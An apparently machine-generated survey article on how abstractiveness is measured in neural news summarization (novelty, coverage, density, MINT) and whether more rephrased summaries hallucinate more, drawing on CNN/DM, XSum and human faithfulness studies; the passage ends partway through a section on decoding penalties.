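# Abstractiveness and hallucination in neural text summarization

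## Copying, rephrasing and hallucination in summaries

Automatic text summarization produces a shorter version of a document that keeps its main information. Since the mid-2010s, most summarization systems have used neural networks, which researchers have usually tested on news articles. Their summaries are fluent, but some contain statements that the article does not support, which researchers call hallucinations. Many researchers have linked hallucinations to rephrasing, and summaries that depart further from the article's wording seem more likely to contain them.

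### From copying to rephrasing

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) gives the usual distinction between extractive and abstractive summarization. Extractive methods build a summary from passages, usually whole sentences, copied from the source. Abstractive methods can also produce words and phrases that are not in the source, as people do when they write an abstract. Extraction is easier because copied text is already grammatical, and most summarization research before neural networks was extractive. But sentences copied from different places do not always read well together, and an extractive system cannot paraphrase or generalize.

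In practice, copying and rephrasing are two ends of a scale. Abstractiveness is the degree to which a summary's wording does not come from the source. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, sort summary sentences by how they were put together. Some are exact copies of a source sentence, and some are a single unbroken piece of one. Others are made by deleting words. For example, "Capybara Joejoe has almost 60,000 followers" comes from a longer sentence that also gave the animal's home city and the name of the social network. A model can also join pieces of two or more source sentences, or, more abstractively, use words that are not in the source. In an example from See and colleagues, a model given a match report containing "victorious" and "win" may write that Germany "beat" Argentina.

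Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, illustrate degrees of abstractiveness with a newspaper report about a giant panda cub at the National Zoo in Washington. According to the report, the cub "made his debut Wednesday in a five-minute explosion of cuteness", which the public could watch only on a live stream because of the coronavirus pandemic; the zoo was closed and had not announced a reopening date. Dreyer and colleagues generated three summaries of the report, each further from its wording, and scored them with MINT, a percentage that measures abstractiveness. A summary made of sentences copied in their original order scores 0, and the score rises as the copied fragments get shorter and new words appear.

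The summary that scores 46.1% reuses much of the report's opening and, at the end, almost copies its statement that the zoo has not said when it will reopen. The 67.2% summary is nearly the same but ends with "It's not clear when the zoo will reopen." Both are correct, but they clumsily describe a video "live-streamed from the zoo's live stream". The 79.5% summary starts well, mentioning the closure and the debut and rephrasing the explosion of cuteness as "a pretty cute moment", but then goes wrong with "The cub was born Wednesday, and the live-streamed birth lasted just five minutes."

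That sentence gets the event wrong. The cub made his debut on Wednesday, appearing on live video for five minutes. He was already five months old, as the local news site DCist confirms in its announcement, *The National Zoo's Giant Panda Cub Is Going Live Today*. The day, the duration and the live stream all come from the report, but the model attached them to a birth that is not in it.

A single example chosen to make a point cannot show how often this happens. In this example, the move from 46.1% to 67.2% did not reduce accuracy, and the 79.5% summary contains successful rephrasing right next to rephrasing that fails.

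### Training on reference summaries

Summarization models learn from a dataset of articles, each paired with a human-written reference summary that the model learns to reproduce one word at a time. Some early models, including the network that See and colleagues built, learned from such a dataset alone. Later models were more often fine-tuned, meaning they first learned general patterns of language from a large body of text and were then trained further on the summarization examples.

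See and colleagues set out the procedure for their own network, and the same basic objective underlies most later summarizers. One part of the network, the encoder, reads the article. Another part, the decoder, receives the previous word of the reference and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Training then adjusts the network to make the actual next word of the reference more probable. For a reference of T words, the quantity to be minimized is

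loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(w\*ₜ)

where w\*ₜ is the reference word at position t and P(w\*ₜ) is the probability the model gave it. If the model gave the reference word a probability of 0.5, that position adds 0.69 to the sum (using natural logarithms). At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. When the trained model summarizes a new article there is no reference to follow, so the decoder receives the last word it produced itself. An early mistake therefore becomes part of the context for everything after it.

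This formula does not measure whether the article supports the summary. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that this kind of training does not necessarily reward a model for staying faithful to its source. If a reference summary contains a year that the article never mentions, training raises the probability of that year just as it would for a word that the model could have copied from the article.

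### CNN/DM and XSum

So it matters where the reference summaries come from. Two news datasets dominate the research, and nobody wrote the references in either one to train a summarizer.

The first, CNN/DM, began as a reading test. In *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015), Hermann, Kočiský and colleagues collected articles from the CNN and Daily Mail websites, along with the bullet-point highlights published with each story. They turned each bullet into a question by blanking out a name. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) introduced a summarization version, which restores the bullets to their original order and treats them as the sentences of one summary.

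Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, built XSum, short for "extreme summarization", because they wanted a dataset on which copying would not work well. BBC articles open with a sentence that summarizes the story, usually written by the article's author. Narayan and colleagues used that sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the source. In one example, the reference reports the deaths of a man and a child after a light aircraft came down on a beach in Portugal. The source begins "Authorities said the incident took place on Sao Joao beach", which is written for someone who has just read the missing sentence. An XSum reference can therefore contain facts that the source never states.

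The table combines the sizes and lengths that See and colleagues and Narayan and colleagues give with the latter's counts of new wording.

| | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Reference summary | Bullet-point highlights | Opening sentence, removed from the article |
| Article–summary pairs | About 312,000 | 226,711 |
| Average length of reference | 56 words and punctuation marks, in 3 to 4 sentences | 23 words, in 1 sentence |
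| Reference words not in the article | 17% | 36% |
| Two-word runs not in the article | 54% | 83% |

Hermann and colleagues described the CNN and Daily Mail bullets as abstractive, while later papers routinely call them extractive. Both descriptions are defensible. Durmus and colleagues found that only 1.4% of CNN/DM reference sentences are exact copies of an article sentence, but about five in six of the words in those references also occur in the article. Papers in this literature often use "extractive" just to mean that summaries are closer to the source than XSum summaries are.

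### Summarizing from an instruction

A large language model can summarize a newspaper's articles without training on that newspaper's summaries. The user supplies the article and asks in ordinary language for a summary. Models became good at this largely through instruction tuning. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) describes instruction tuning as rewriting many language tasks as prompts and updating the model's parameters on them. Developers train the model either on example answers or with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from scores given to its outputs.

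Fine-tuned and prompted summarizers differ in how much they copy. In *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*, Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) gave an instruction-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 recent news articles, each followed by "Summarize the above article in N sentences", with N set to three for CNN articles and one for BBC articles. They compared it with BRIO, a summarizer with one version fine-tuned on CNN/DM and another on XSum. In BRIO's summaries, 12.1% of the words were new on the CNN articles and 24.6% on the BBC articles. For GPT-3 the figures were 16.3% and 16.4%. BRIO's rephrasing reflected the reference summaries each version was trained on, whereas GPT-3 rephrased to about the same degree in both settings.

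GPT-3's tendencies also came from its training, and Goyal and colleagues did not know exactly what it was trained on. Working from an instruction does not make a model highly abstractive, either. *Not too long do read* (2025), a study of very short summaries of scientific papers, found that human researchers used more new wording than any of the language models it tested.

### Faithfulness, factuality and hallucination

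A summary is faithful if the source supports its statements, and factual if those statements are true. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) illustrates the difference with an example in which the input text dates the founding of Google to 2001 and the model's output dates it to 1998. The output is factually correct but unfaithful to the text, whereas a summary that repeated the 2001 date would be faithful but false.

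In summarization, a hallucination is any part of a summary that the source does not support. Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations by where their material comes from. Their main example is an article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely main rival, but one model's summary began "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan". This is an intrinsic hallucination because the person and the office both appear in the article, but the model combined them wrongly. The panda cub's birth is also an intrinsic hallucination.

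An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the source, and the addition can be true. A different model placed the mayoral election in 2016, which is correct and appears in the journalist's reference summary, though not in the article. Another model wrongly called the candidate "Nigel Goldsmith". Annotators in this study judged over 90% of the models' extrinsic hallucinations to be wrong.

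Maynez and colleagues report no consensus among researchers on whether adding true information that is not in the source counts as a fault. They would accept correct background knowledge that improves a summary, but that is a judgement about usefulness, and the addition does not make the summary more faithful to its source.

Maynez and colleagues explicitly exclude correct paraphrases from hallucination, along with anything a reader can infer from the document. For example, "It's not clear when the zoo will reopen" puts information from the source document into new words. What counts as inference is less clear. Maynez and colleagues imagine an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of President without connecting the two. A journalist who then writes "President Obama" has, by their definition, produced an intrinsic hallucination, though few readers would object.

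Other papers define these terms differently. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality* has "factuality" in its title but measures consistency with the input, which is faithfulness. Many recent papers, including *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), use "intrinsic" only for statements that contradict the source, a narrower definition than that of Maynez and colleagues. One of their models called Goldsmith a "former London mayoral candidate", which the article neither confirms nor denies. They count this as intrinsic because the model misused the article's own terms, but a test for contradiction could miss it. *The Map of Misbelief* defines extrinsic hallucination against a model's training data instead of the source document.

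The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word from machine translation, where it referred to output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarization, to its present loose use for almost any fluent falsehood. Hallucination rates for general-knowledge quizzes and for summaries therefore measure different things.

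### Is rephrasing the risk?

Abstractiveness may lead to hallucination because rewriting a sentence gives the model a chance to change its meaning, while copying rarely introduces an error. Consistent with this, Durmus and colleagues found that summaries that shared less wording with their source were more likely to be unfaithful, across several systems and both news datasets.

Some researchers treat new wording itself as a sign of possible hallucination. In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) measure how far a generated summary departs from the article's wording, divide that by the same measure for the reference summary, and label the generated summary "high hallucination risk" when the ratio is large enough. In their test of an XSum-trained model on 50 CNN/DM articles, 22 summaries received this label. Because the label depends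 only on word overlap, an accurate paraphrase can receive it as easily as an invented fact.

It can also miss errors made almost entirely of copied words. Durmus and colleagues describe an article on the death of the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898. A model wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898." The model copied both parts of that statement from the article, but joining them turned her date of birth into her date of death.

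Summaries that rephrase their source can be accurate and summaries that copy from it can contain errors, yet abstractiveness and hallucination often rise together. Rewording may be hard for these models, in which case they lose some faithfulness when they copy less. But the most abstractive models in the early comparisons were also trained on XSum, whose reference summaries can contain facts missing from the articles. The models may have learned both the new wording and the unsupported content from those references, and better training could then remove the unsupported content without making the models copy more.

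## How abstractiveness is measured

To test whether abstractive summaries contain more hallucinations, researchers need to measure abstractiveness. They almost always do this by comparing the summary's words with the source's. Some measures count single words and others give extra weight to long copied sequences, so the same summary can score as quite abstractive on one measure but close to its source on another.

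Dreyer and colleagues give a pair of sentences short enough to score by hand. The 15-word source is "the supreme court reserved its verdict on a batch of pleas which have raised ...". The summary is identical except that it replaces "verdict" with "decision" and "which" with "that".

### New words and copied fragments

Most papers report the share of novel n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n words. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (2018) defines it as

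novelty(n) = (distinct n-grams in the summary that are not in the source) / (distinct n-grams in the summary)

Two of the 15 words in the court summary (13.3%) are new. The share rises quickly for longer runs of words, because every run that contains a new word is also new. It is 28.6% for two-word runs (4 of 14), 46.2% for three-word runs (6 of 13) and 66.7% for four-word runs (8 of 12). A reader who saw only the four-word figure might think that much more had been rewritten than two swapped words.

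Novelty figures from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same dataset. Narayan and colleagues found that 36% of the words in XSum's reference summaries were not in the article. Durmus and colleagues found 39%, and *Don't Say What You Don't Know* (2022) found 50%. The figures may differ because some papers count every word and others count only distinct words. Common words such as "the" occur many times and are nearly always in the article, so counting each one only once makes a summary look more novel.

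Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018), in *Newsroom*, introduced two other widely used measures, coverage and density, to describe a dataset of 1.3 million news summaries from 38 publishers. Both start by finding the fragments that the summary shares with its source. The procedure goes through the summary from left to right. At each word, it looks for the longest run starting there that also occurs somewhere in the source, marks that run as a copied fragment and jumps to the word after it. If the word is nowhere in the source, the procedure marks it as new and moves on by one. Then

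coverage = (1/|S|) × Σ |f|

density = (1/|S|) × Σ |f|²

where |S| is the number of words in the summary, |f| is the number of words in a fragment, and the sums run over all the fragments.

The court summary has fragments of 5, 5 and 3 words. Its coverage is (5 + 5 + 3)/15, or 86.7%, and its density is (25 + 25 + 9)/15, or 3.93. Since a single matching word counts as a fragment, coverage is the share of summary words that appear in the source. Density also depends on how long the copied fragments are. If the same 13 words had come from 13 different places in a longer source, coverage would still be 86.7%, but density would drop to 0.87.

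The difference matters in practice. In the legal datasets that *LexSumm and LexT5* (2024) describes, more than 80% of the words in the summaries also occur in the source. Coverage is lower for two-word runs, which suggests that many of those words are scattered through the source rather than copied as phrases. Researchers still use both measures, and *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formulas to answers that language models write from a supplied text.

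### Types of copying

Durmus and colleagues measure abstractiveness by classifying how each summary sentence copies from the source. They test the sentence against four classes in order and assign it to the first one that fits: sentence extraction (an exact copy of a source sentence), span extraction (one unbroken piece of a source sentence), word extraction (a source sentence with words deleted) and perfect fusion (pieces of several source sentences, joined in their original order).

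A set of summaries then gets a percentage for each class. These percentages can reveal differences that a count of new words misses. Durmus and colleagues compared systems trained on CNN/DM, including See and colleagues' network and Bottom-Up, which first selects which words it may copy. Fewer than 1% of the words in either system's output were new, but See and colleagues' network copied 35% of its sentences whole, while Bottom-Up copied only 8% whole and more often deleted words or joined pieces of different sentences.

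The classes are strict, however. The court summary copies 13 of its 15 words from the source but fits no class, because "decision" does not occur in the source. Around 59% of reference sentences in CNN/DM and 98% in XSum also fit no class, and the scheme does not show how much those sentences copy.

### MINT

Dreyer and colleagues designed MINT to detect long stretches of copying that small edits interrupt. It combines five shares. The first four, p₁ to p₄, are the proportions of the summary's one-, two-, three- and four-word runs that occur in the source. The fifth, lcsr, uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Its length divided by the length of the summary gives lcsr. MINT is one minus the harmonic mean of the five:

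MINT = 1 − 5 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄ + 1/lcsr)

For the court summary, the components are as follows.

| Component | Copied | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ (single words) | 13 | 15 | 86.7% |
| p₂ (two-word runs) | 10 | 14 | 71.4% |
| p₃ (three-word runs) | 7 | 13 | 53.8% |
| p₄ (four-word runs) | 4 | 12 | 33.3% |
| lcsr | 13 | 15 | 86.7% |

(Dreyer and colleagues give 12/15 for the last row, but 13 words match in order.) The five reciprocals add to 8.56, so the harmonic mean is 58.4% and MINT is about 42%. The published version also smooths the n-gram counts, because the harmonic mean would otherwise be zero or undefined for a summary with no copied four-word run.

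A harmonic mean stays close to its smallest component, here the four-word runs. With an ordinary average, the same summary would score about 34%.

*Diverse Beam Search for Increased Novelty in Abstractive Summarization* (2018) points out that a score based only on the longest common subsequence ignores the rest of the summary. A summary made of two copied passages could then score the same as one that is half copied and half new. The n-gram shares in MINT account for the second copied passage.

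On this scale, the reference summaries average 59.6% for CNN/DM and 87.8% for XSum. Dreyer and colleagues also scored summaries by BART, a pretrained model, with one version fine-tuned on each dataset. The XSum version averaged 80.2%, but the CNN/DM version averaged only 16.8%, so it typically copied far more closely than the court summary does. Density also indicated more copying by the CNN/DM version, at 15.4 compared with 2.4 for the XSum version.

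### New wording and new content

If the summary had said that the court reserved its "budget" instead of its "decision", it would be false, but it would still have two new words out of 15, fragments of 5, 5 and 3 words, a coverage of 86.7%, a density of 3.93 and a MINT score of about 42%.

These measures all depend on whether a word is new, without considering its meaning. When a model adds a detail that is not in the source, the words for that detail are usually new too, so an extrinsic hallucination tends to raise the abstractiveness score by itself. If two models paraphrase equally often and without error, but one also invents dates and names, that model will score as more abstractive and less faithful, even though paraphrasing caused none of its errors. Some of the correlation between abstractiveness and extrinsic hallucination therefore comes from how abstractiveness is measured.

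This does not apply to intrinsic hallucinations in the same way, since a model can produce them by rearranging the source's words. Grusky and colleagues similarly warn that a summary with high coverage, which takes most of its words from the article, can reorder those words to convey ideas that the article does not contain.

*Don't Say What You Don't Know* provides the best direct evidence of how much new wording is new content. It measured novelty in reference summaries and then had people mark the words that the source did not directly support.

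| Reference summaries | Words not in the source | Words people marked as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 17.2% | 1.6% |
| XSum | 49.9% | 17.8% |

CNN/DM references have about eleven new words for every unsupported one, and XSum references have fewer than three. A new word in an XSum reference is therefore much more likely to introduce content the article does not support. The share of new words is 33 percentage points higher in XSum's references than in CNN/DM's, and the share of unsupported words is 16 points higher. If most unsupported words are also new, as seems likely, up to half of the difference in "abstractiveness" between the two datasets could come from added content rather than rewording. These figures are rough because the manual check covered only twenty examples from each dataset and the novelty counts come from a larger set.

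Both kinds of new word can appear in the same summary. In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) tested the network that See and colleagues built, which has a numerical switch between copying a word from the article and generating one from its vocabulary. Wilber and colleagues set a minimum value for the switch, which forced the network to generate more. One input article reports that the footballer Raheem Sterling "has managed just six goals this season". With the minimum at 0.75, one sentence of the summary replaced "managed" with "scored", a fair paraphrase, but the next wrongly gave him "just three goals". "Scored" and "three" each count as one new word.

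Only a comparison with the source can show whether a summary's new wording is a good paraphrase, but researchers have sometimes assumed that it is. *Point-less* (2019), which describes a way of making summaries more abstractive, reports that most of the frequent new words were verbs and that the summaries did not get longer. The paper says this suggests that the new n-grams are valid rephrasings. But an error such as replacing "killed" with "injured" would also introduce a new verb and leave the length unchanged.

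A summary with a low abstractiveness score can still contain hallucinations. *SummVis* (2021), which presents a tool for inspecting summaries, shows one by the model PEGASUS that copies several sentences from a CNN/DM article and then inserts "David Wheeler", a name that is not in the article. An invented two-word name lowers coverage by less than four percentage points in a summary of 56 words, the average length of a CNN/DM reference.

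### The Abstraction Ratio

The "high hallucination risk" label that Katwe and colleagues proposed in 2026 rests on a measure of this kind, which they call the Abstraction Ratio:

AR = (1 − c_S)³ / ((1 − c_R)³ + ε)

Here c_S is the share of the generated summary that overlaps with the source, c_R is the same share for the reference summary, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A ratio of 1 means the generated summary has as much new wording as the reference. Katwe and colleagues calculate the ratio for single words, two-word runs and the longest common subsequence, but they use only the two-word version to assign risk, counting a ratio above 2 as high risk.

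One study tested four models on 50 articles from XSum and 50 from CNN/DM. BART and a smaller version of it, DistilBART, had been trained on CNN/DM, PEGASUS on XSum, and the multilingual model mT5 on neither. For the CNN/DM articles, PEGASUS's summaries received 22 high-risk labels (44%), mT5's received 10, BART's 2 and DistilBART's 1.

The 44% is the share of summaries with considerably more new wording than their references. Katwe and colleagues did not check these flags against human labels of hallucination, so their study does not show how many of the 22 flagged summaries contained an unsupported statement.

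The formula also makes the label easy to trigger. Because the formula cubes these shares, the ratio passes 2 once the summary's share of new two-word runs is about 1.26 times the reference's. For example, a summary with 64% new two-word runs passes 2 if the reference has 50%, and a summary with 13% does if the reference has 10%.

The label also depends heavily on how the reference was written. On XSum articles, only 3 of the 50 PEGASUS summaries were high risk, even though about 32% of the words in those summaries were new, against 25% on CNN/DM. The ratio stays low because XSum's references are themselves highly abstractive. A summary could even invent as much as an XSum reference adds and still fall in the range that Katwe and colleagues call balanced. The 44% may mainly be due to a model that learned to write in the XSum style summarizing articles whose references stay closer to the source.

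### Length and compression

Katwe and colleagues object, fairly, that the share of novel n-grams doesn't account for the length of the source. A 20-word summary with ten new words gets the same score whether its source has 100 words or 10,000, although a longer source offers many more chances for a word to match.

Dreyer and colleagues measured this effect on Multi-News, a dataset in which each summary covers several articles. When they cut the combined articles to 800 words, the reference summaries had an average MINT score of 72.8%. Cutting the articles to 500 words raised the score to 78.2%, because it removed some of the text that the unchanged summaries overlapped with. Conversely, in *A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal* (2020), coverage rose as the dataset's creators added more source articles for each summary.

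Measured abstractiveness can also depend on which source text a summary is compared with. *Not too long do read* found more new wording in researchers' summaries of scientific papers than in language models' summaries, but it compared each summary with the paper's abstract. A term that appeared in the body of the paper but not in the abstract would count as new, so the difference could come partly from researchers including information missing from the abstract.

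Katwe and colleagues try to correct for length in a companion score, Summary Abstraction, which multiplies (1 − c_S)³ by the harmonic mean of the two texts' lengths. However, source length has little effect on the score when the summary is much shorter. For a 20-word summary, the harmonic mean is 33.3 with a 100-word source and 39.9 with a 10,000-word source, so making the source a hundred times longer raises the score by only a fifth. Doubling the length of the summary nearly doubles the score when the source is long.

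Summary length affects the other measures too. Density cannot exceed the number of words in the summary, so a fully copied summary has a density of 23 at the typical XSum length of 23 words and 56 at the typical CNN/DM length of 56 words. Novelty has the reverse problem, because a three-word summary can easily reach 100%. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* used novelty as a reward during training and adjusted it by the ratio of the generated summary's length to the reference's, so that a model could not get a high reward just by producing shorter summaries.

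Grusky and colleagues define compression, which is distinct from abstractiveness, as the number of words in the source divided by the number in the summary. A writer who has to fit a long passage into one sentence cannot copy much of it, so Durmus and colleagues expect sentences that draw on more of the source to copy fewer words. Dataset comparisons are consistent with this. In *LexSumm and LexT5*, the most extractive collection has a low compression ratio and the most abstractive has a high one. *CNewSum* (2021) likewise reports that summaries in datasets from the Chinese social network Weibo tend to have high compression and more new wording.

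Heavy compression could also cause errors of its own, because the model has to select and combine more material. XSum's reference summaries are shorter and more abstractive than CNN/DM's, and they contain more unsupported words, so a difference in hallucination between the two datasets could come from any of these three factors.

However, longer summaries do not always copy more. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) compared language models that write out intermediate reasoning with models that do not, on two datasets of everyday dialogues. The reasoning models wrote longer summaries, with more new wording and lower coverage. The paper interprets this as a possible loss of fidelity to the dialogue, but coverage would also be lower if the reasoning models had simply explained the conversation in their own words.

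### Separating paraphrase from new content

Several measures are meant to distinguish useful new wording from the rest. For example, *BLooP* (2026) counts a new n-gram as correct only if the reference summary also contains it. When the language model Llama summarized CNN/DM articles, fewer than 5% of its new words passed this test. The rest were not necessarily wrong, because there are many ways to paraphrase a sentence and the reference contains just one. An unsupported detail would also pass the test if the reference included it.

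Another approach is to compare meanings. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) represents texts as vectors and defines an output's novelty as its distance from the most similar document in the model's training data. Researchers could measure a summary's distance from its source article in the same way. "Verdict" and "decision" should then be close together, but "six goals" and "three goals" might be too, since they are about the same subject.

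Other measures focus on the words most likely to carry facts. *Using Multimodal and Language-Agnostic Sentence Embeddings for Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports coverage and a score for the risk of hallucinated named entities, such as people and places. This measures copying and hallucination separately, but the entity score would miss the court's "budget", which is not a named entity.

Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, go further and check entities, relations (who did what to whom) and quantities. To allow for legitimate rewording, they count a figure within 5% of the original as a match, and also a half-year total that equals the sum of two quarters in the source. The basic version still compares entities as strings, however. In one medical example, it treated "heart attack" as new content because the source used "myocardial infarction", and its entity score ranked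 an accurate summary below one with invented conditions. Adding a medical vocabulary that links synonyms corrected the entity ranking, but the combined score still put the inaccurate summary slightly ahead.

CHI also penalizes summaries for leaving out what the reference includes, so it does not measure only faithfulness. Across 16 summarization systems, its correlation with human ratings of consistency with the source was 0.25, compared with 0.51 for the relation score alone.

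Human annotators can judge directly whether a summary's content can be inferred from the source. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) classifies each named entity in a summary as inferable from the source, added but true, or added and false. CNewSum labels whole summaries by whether a reader could deduce them from the article or would need outside knowledge.

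Added content is not always a mistake, particularly in summaries for people who could not follow the source. *PlainQAFact* (2025) deals with plain-language summaries of biomedical research, which often define terms or give background that the abstract leaves out. Annotators classified 44% of the sentences in its benchmark as added explanation. The method identifies such sentences and checks them against retrieved medical knowledge, because the abstract alone cannot confirm them. The explanations still count as extrinsic hallucinations.

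## Whether more abstractive summaries are less faithful

The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) states as a general rule that abstractive summarization is more prone to hallucination than extractive summarization. The most direct evidence comes from three studies, published between 2020 and 2023, in which people judged the output of fine-tuned models. All three found that summaries tend to be less faithful when they copy less from the source. The studies differ in how much else changed along with the amount of copying. One compared systems with different designs and training data, another trained the same model on different reference summaries, and the third changed only how a trained model chose its words.

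### Comparing different systems

Durmus and colleagues collected judgements on five systems. They tested See and colleagues' network on both CNN/DM and XSum, along with BERTSUM, whose encoder starts from the pretrained language model BERT. They used only CNN/DM to test Bottom-Up and FastRL, which picks out important sentences and then rewrites them, and only XSum to test TConv, which Narayan and colleagues designed for that dataset.

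The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 output sentences for each pairing of system and dataset. They excluded sentences that exactly copied all or a continuous part of a source sentence, since these are very likely to be faithful. Five annotators then judged whether each remaining sentence made sense on its own. This step removed sentences like "Chelsea beat Chelsea 5-3 in the Premier League on Saturday", because people in a pilot had disagreed about whether they were faithful. From the sentences that at least four annotators found meaningful, the researchers sampled 200 and asked people to compare them with the source. The faithfulness score is the share of annotators who chose "faithful", averaged over the sentences.

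| Training data | System | New three-word runs | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | See and colleagues' network | 13% | 70.1% |
| CNN/DM | FastRL | 50% | 68.3% |
| CNN/DM | Bottom-Up | 42% | 64.2% |
| CNN/DM | BERTSUM | 39% | 95.0% |
| XSum | See and colleagues' network | 97% | 40.3% |
| XSum | TConv | 99% | 39.0% |
| XSum | BERTSUM | 98% | 60.5% |

The two systems evaluated on both datasets are much less faithful on XSum, where BERTSUM scores 34 points lower and See and colleagues' network scores 30 points lower. But the datasets also differ in summary length and in how much unsupported content their reference summaries contain, so we cannot attribute the drop to rephrasing alone.

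Within each dataset, the relation between abstractiveness and faithfulness mostly disappears. On CNN/DM, BERTSUM's sentences contained about three times as many new three-word sequences as those from See and colleagues' network, yet BERTSUM scored 25 points higher on faithfulness. On XSum, the three systems were almost equally abstractive, and BERTSUM was again ahead, by about 20 points.

Excluding copied sentences explains part of the CNN/DM result. See and colleagues' network copies about 70% of its summary sentences from the source, either as whole sentences or as single pieces of them, so its score of 70.1% covers only the other 30%. If all the excluded sentences were faithful, the network's score over all its sentences would be about 91%. Dreyer and colleagues later had people judge CNN/DM summaries from the same four systems with the copies included, and their results are fairly close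 to this estimate.

| System | Sentences excluded as copies | Estimated faithfulness with copies included | Faithfulness in the later study |
|---|---|---|---|
| See and colleagues' network | 70% | 91% | 92.5% |
| FastRL | 49% | 84% | 81.5% |
| Bottom-Up | 26% | 73% | 67.3% |
| BERTSUM | 14% | 96% | 90.0% |

See and colleagues' network is about as faithful as BERTSUM when the sentences it copied are counted, mostly because of that copying. Nearly a third of the judgements on the sentences it rewrote were "unfaithful".

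However, copying does not explain all the differences in faithfulness between systems. Dreyer and colleagues also tested BART, whose CNN/DM summaries had an average MINT score of 16.8%, close to Bottom-Up's 17.2%. People judged 91.2% of BART's summaries faithful but only 67.3% of Bottom-Up's.

Faithfulness scores from different studies are not directly comparable. BERTSUM scored 60.5% on XSum in the earlier study and 36.8% in the later one, by Dreyer and colleagues. The lower score is surprising because the later study put the missing first sentence back into each BBC article before people judged the summaries, which should have made more statements count as supported. The earlier study removed nonsensical sentences, which may explain some of the difference. The two studies also chose annotators and combined their answers differently.

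### Training one model on different references

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) used a single model, BART, and varied how much its training references copied from their sources. They avoided CNN/DM because its references stay very close to the articles, and XSum because many of its references contain hallucinations. Their main news dataset was Gigaword, which has about four million examples, each pairing the first sentence of a news article (the source) with its headline (the reference).

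They calculated the coverage of every headline, sorted the examples into four groups of roughly equal size, and fine-tuned a separate copy of BART on each group. Each model then summarized a sample of 200 articles, and three annotators judged every summary.

Models trained on more extractive headlines produced more extractive output, which was also more faithful. From the least to the most extractive training set, output coverage was 50.3%, 60.6%, 73.6% and 86.9%, and faithfulness was 71.8%, 79.5%, 86.7% and 89.2%.

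This is better evidence than a comparison of CNN/DM with XSum. All four models have the same design. In every group, the average source has 31 or 32 words and the average headline has about eight, so differences in length or compression cannot explain the result.

The benefit of copying also shrank as copying increased. Of the two most abstractive models, the one with ten more points of coverage was almost eight points more faithful. Of the two most extractive, the one with thirteen more points of coverage was only 2.5 points more faithful, a difference that could be due to chance in a sample of 200.

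Ladhak and colleagues found the same trend on WikiHow, a collection of how-to instructions with one-sentence summaries. Two of the paper's tables have conflicting labels for the WikiHow coverage and faithfulness columns, so the Gigaword figures are safer to use.

The quartile models still do not isolate the effect of rephrasing, because new words in a headline can also be new content. *Controlling the Amount of Verbatim Copying in Abstractive Summarization* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a Gigaword example in which German growth will halt "next year" in the source but "in 2009" in the headline. The group with the lowest coverage probably has more headlines like this, so a model trained on it could learn to add details as well as to paraphrase.

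Ladhak and colleagues also used the human judgements to choose among the four models' summaries of each article. They picked the most faithful summary and, among equally faithful ones, the most abstractive. The chosen summaries had an average coverage of 63.6% and a faithfulness of 98.0%, whereas the quartile model with the closest coverage had a faithfulness of 79.5%. The 98.0% is optimistic, because they used the same judgements to select the summaries and to score them. Even so, for most articles at least one of the models seems to have produced a faithful summary, often with a good deal of new wording.

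### Changing only the decoding

Dreyer and colleagues took fine-tuned BART models and had each one summarize the same articles several times, changing only the penalty or reward for copying during decoding. Any difference between one model's sets of summaries must therefore come from that change.

A summarizer normally searches for the summary to which it assigns the highest probability. Dreyer and colleagues multiplied this probability by a penalty for every fragment copied from the source:

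penalty = 2^(−|f|²/h²)

Here |f| is the number of words in the fragment, and h is a number the researchers set. When a fragment is h words long, the exponent is −1 and the penalty is one half. With h = 4, copying a single word multiplies the summary's probability by 0.96, copying four words in a row multiplies it by 0.5, and copying eight in a row multiplies it by 0.06. A smaller h makes the penalty harsher. With h = 2, a four-word fragment gets the same penalty as an eight-word fragment with h = 4.

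Because the formula squares the length, one long fragment lowers the probability far more than many short ones. With h = 4, copying ten words in a row multiplies the probability by about 0.013, while copying the same ten words from ten separate places multiplies it by 0.65.

The model generates one word at a time, so the decoder has to apply the penalty in steps. If the next word would extend a copied fragment to length l, the decoder multiplies that word's probability by the penalty for l words and divides it by the penalty already applied for l − 1 words. The resulting factor, 2^(−(2l−1)/h²), gets smaller as the fragment gets longer.

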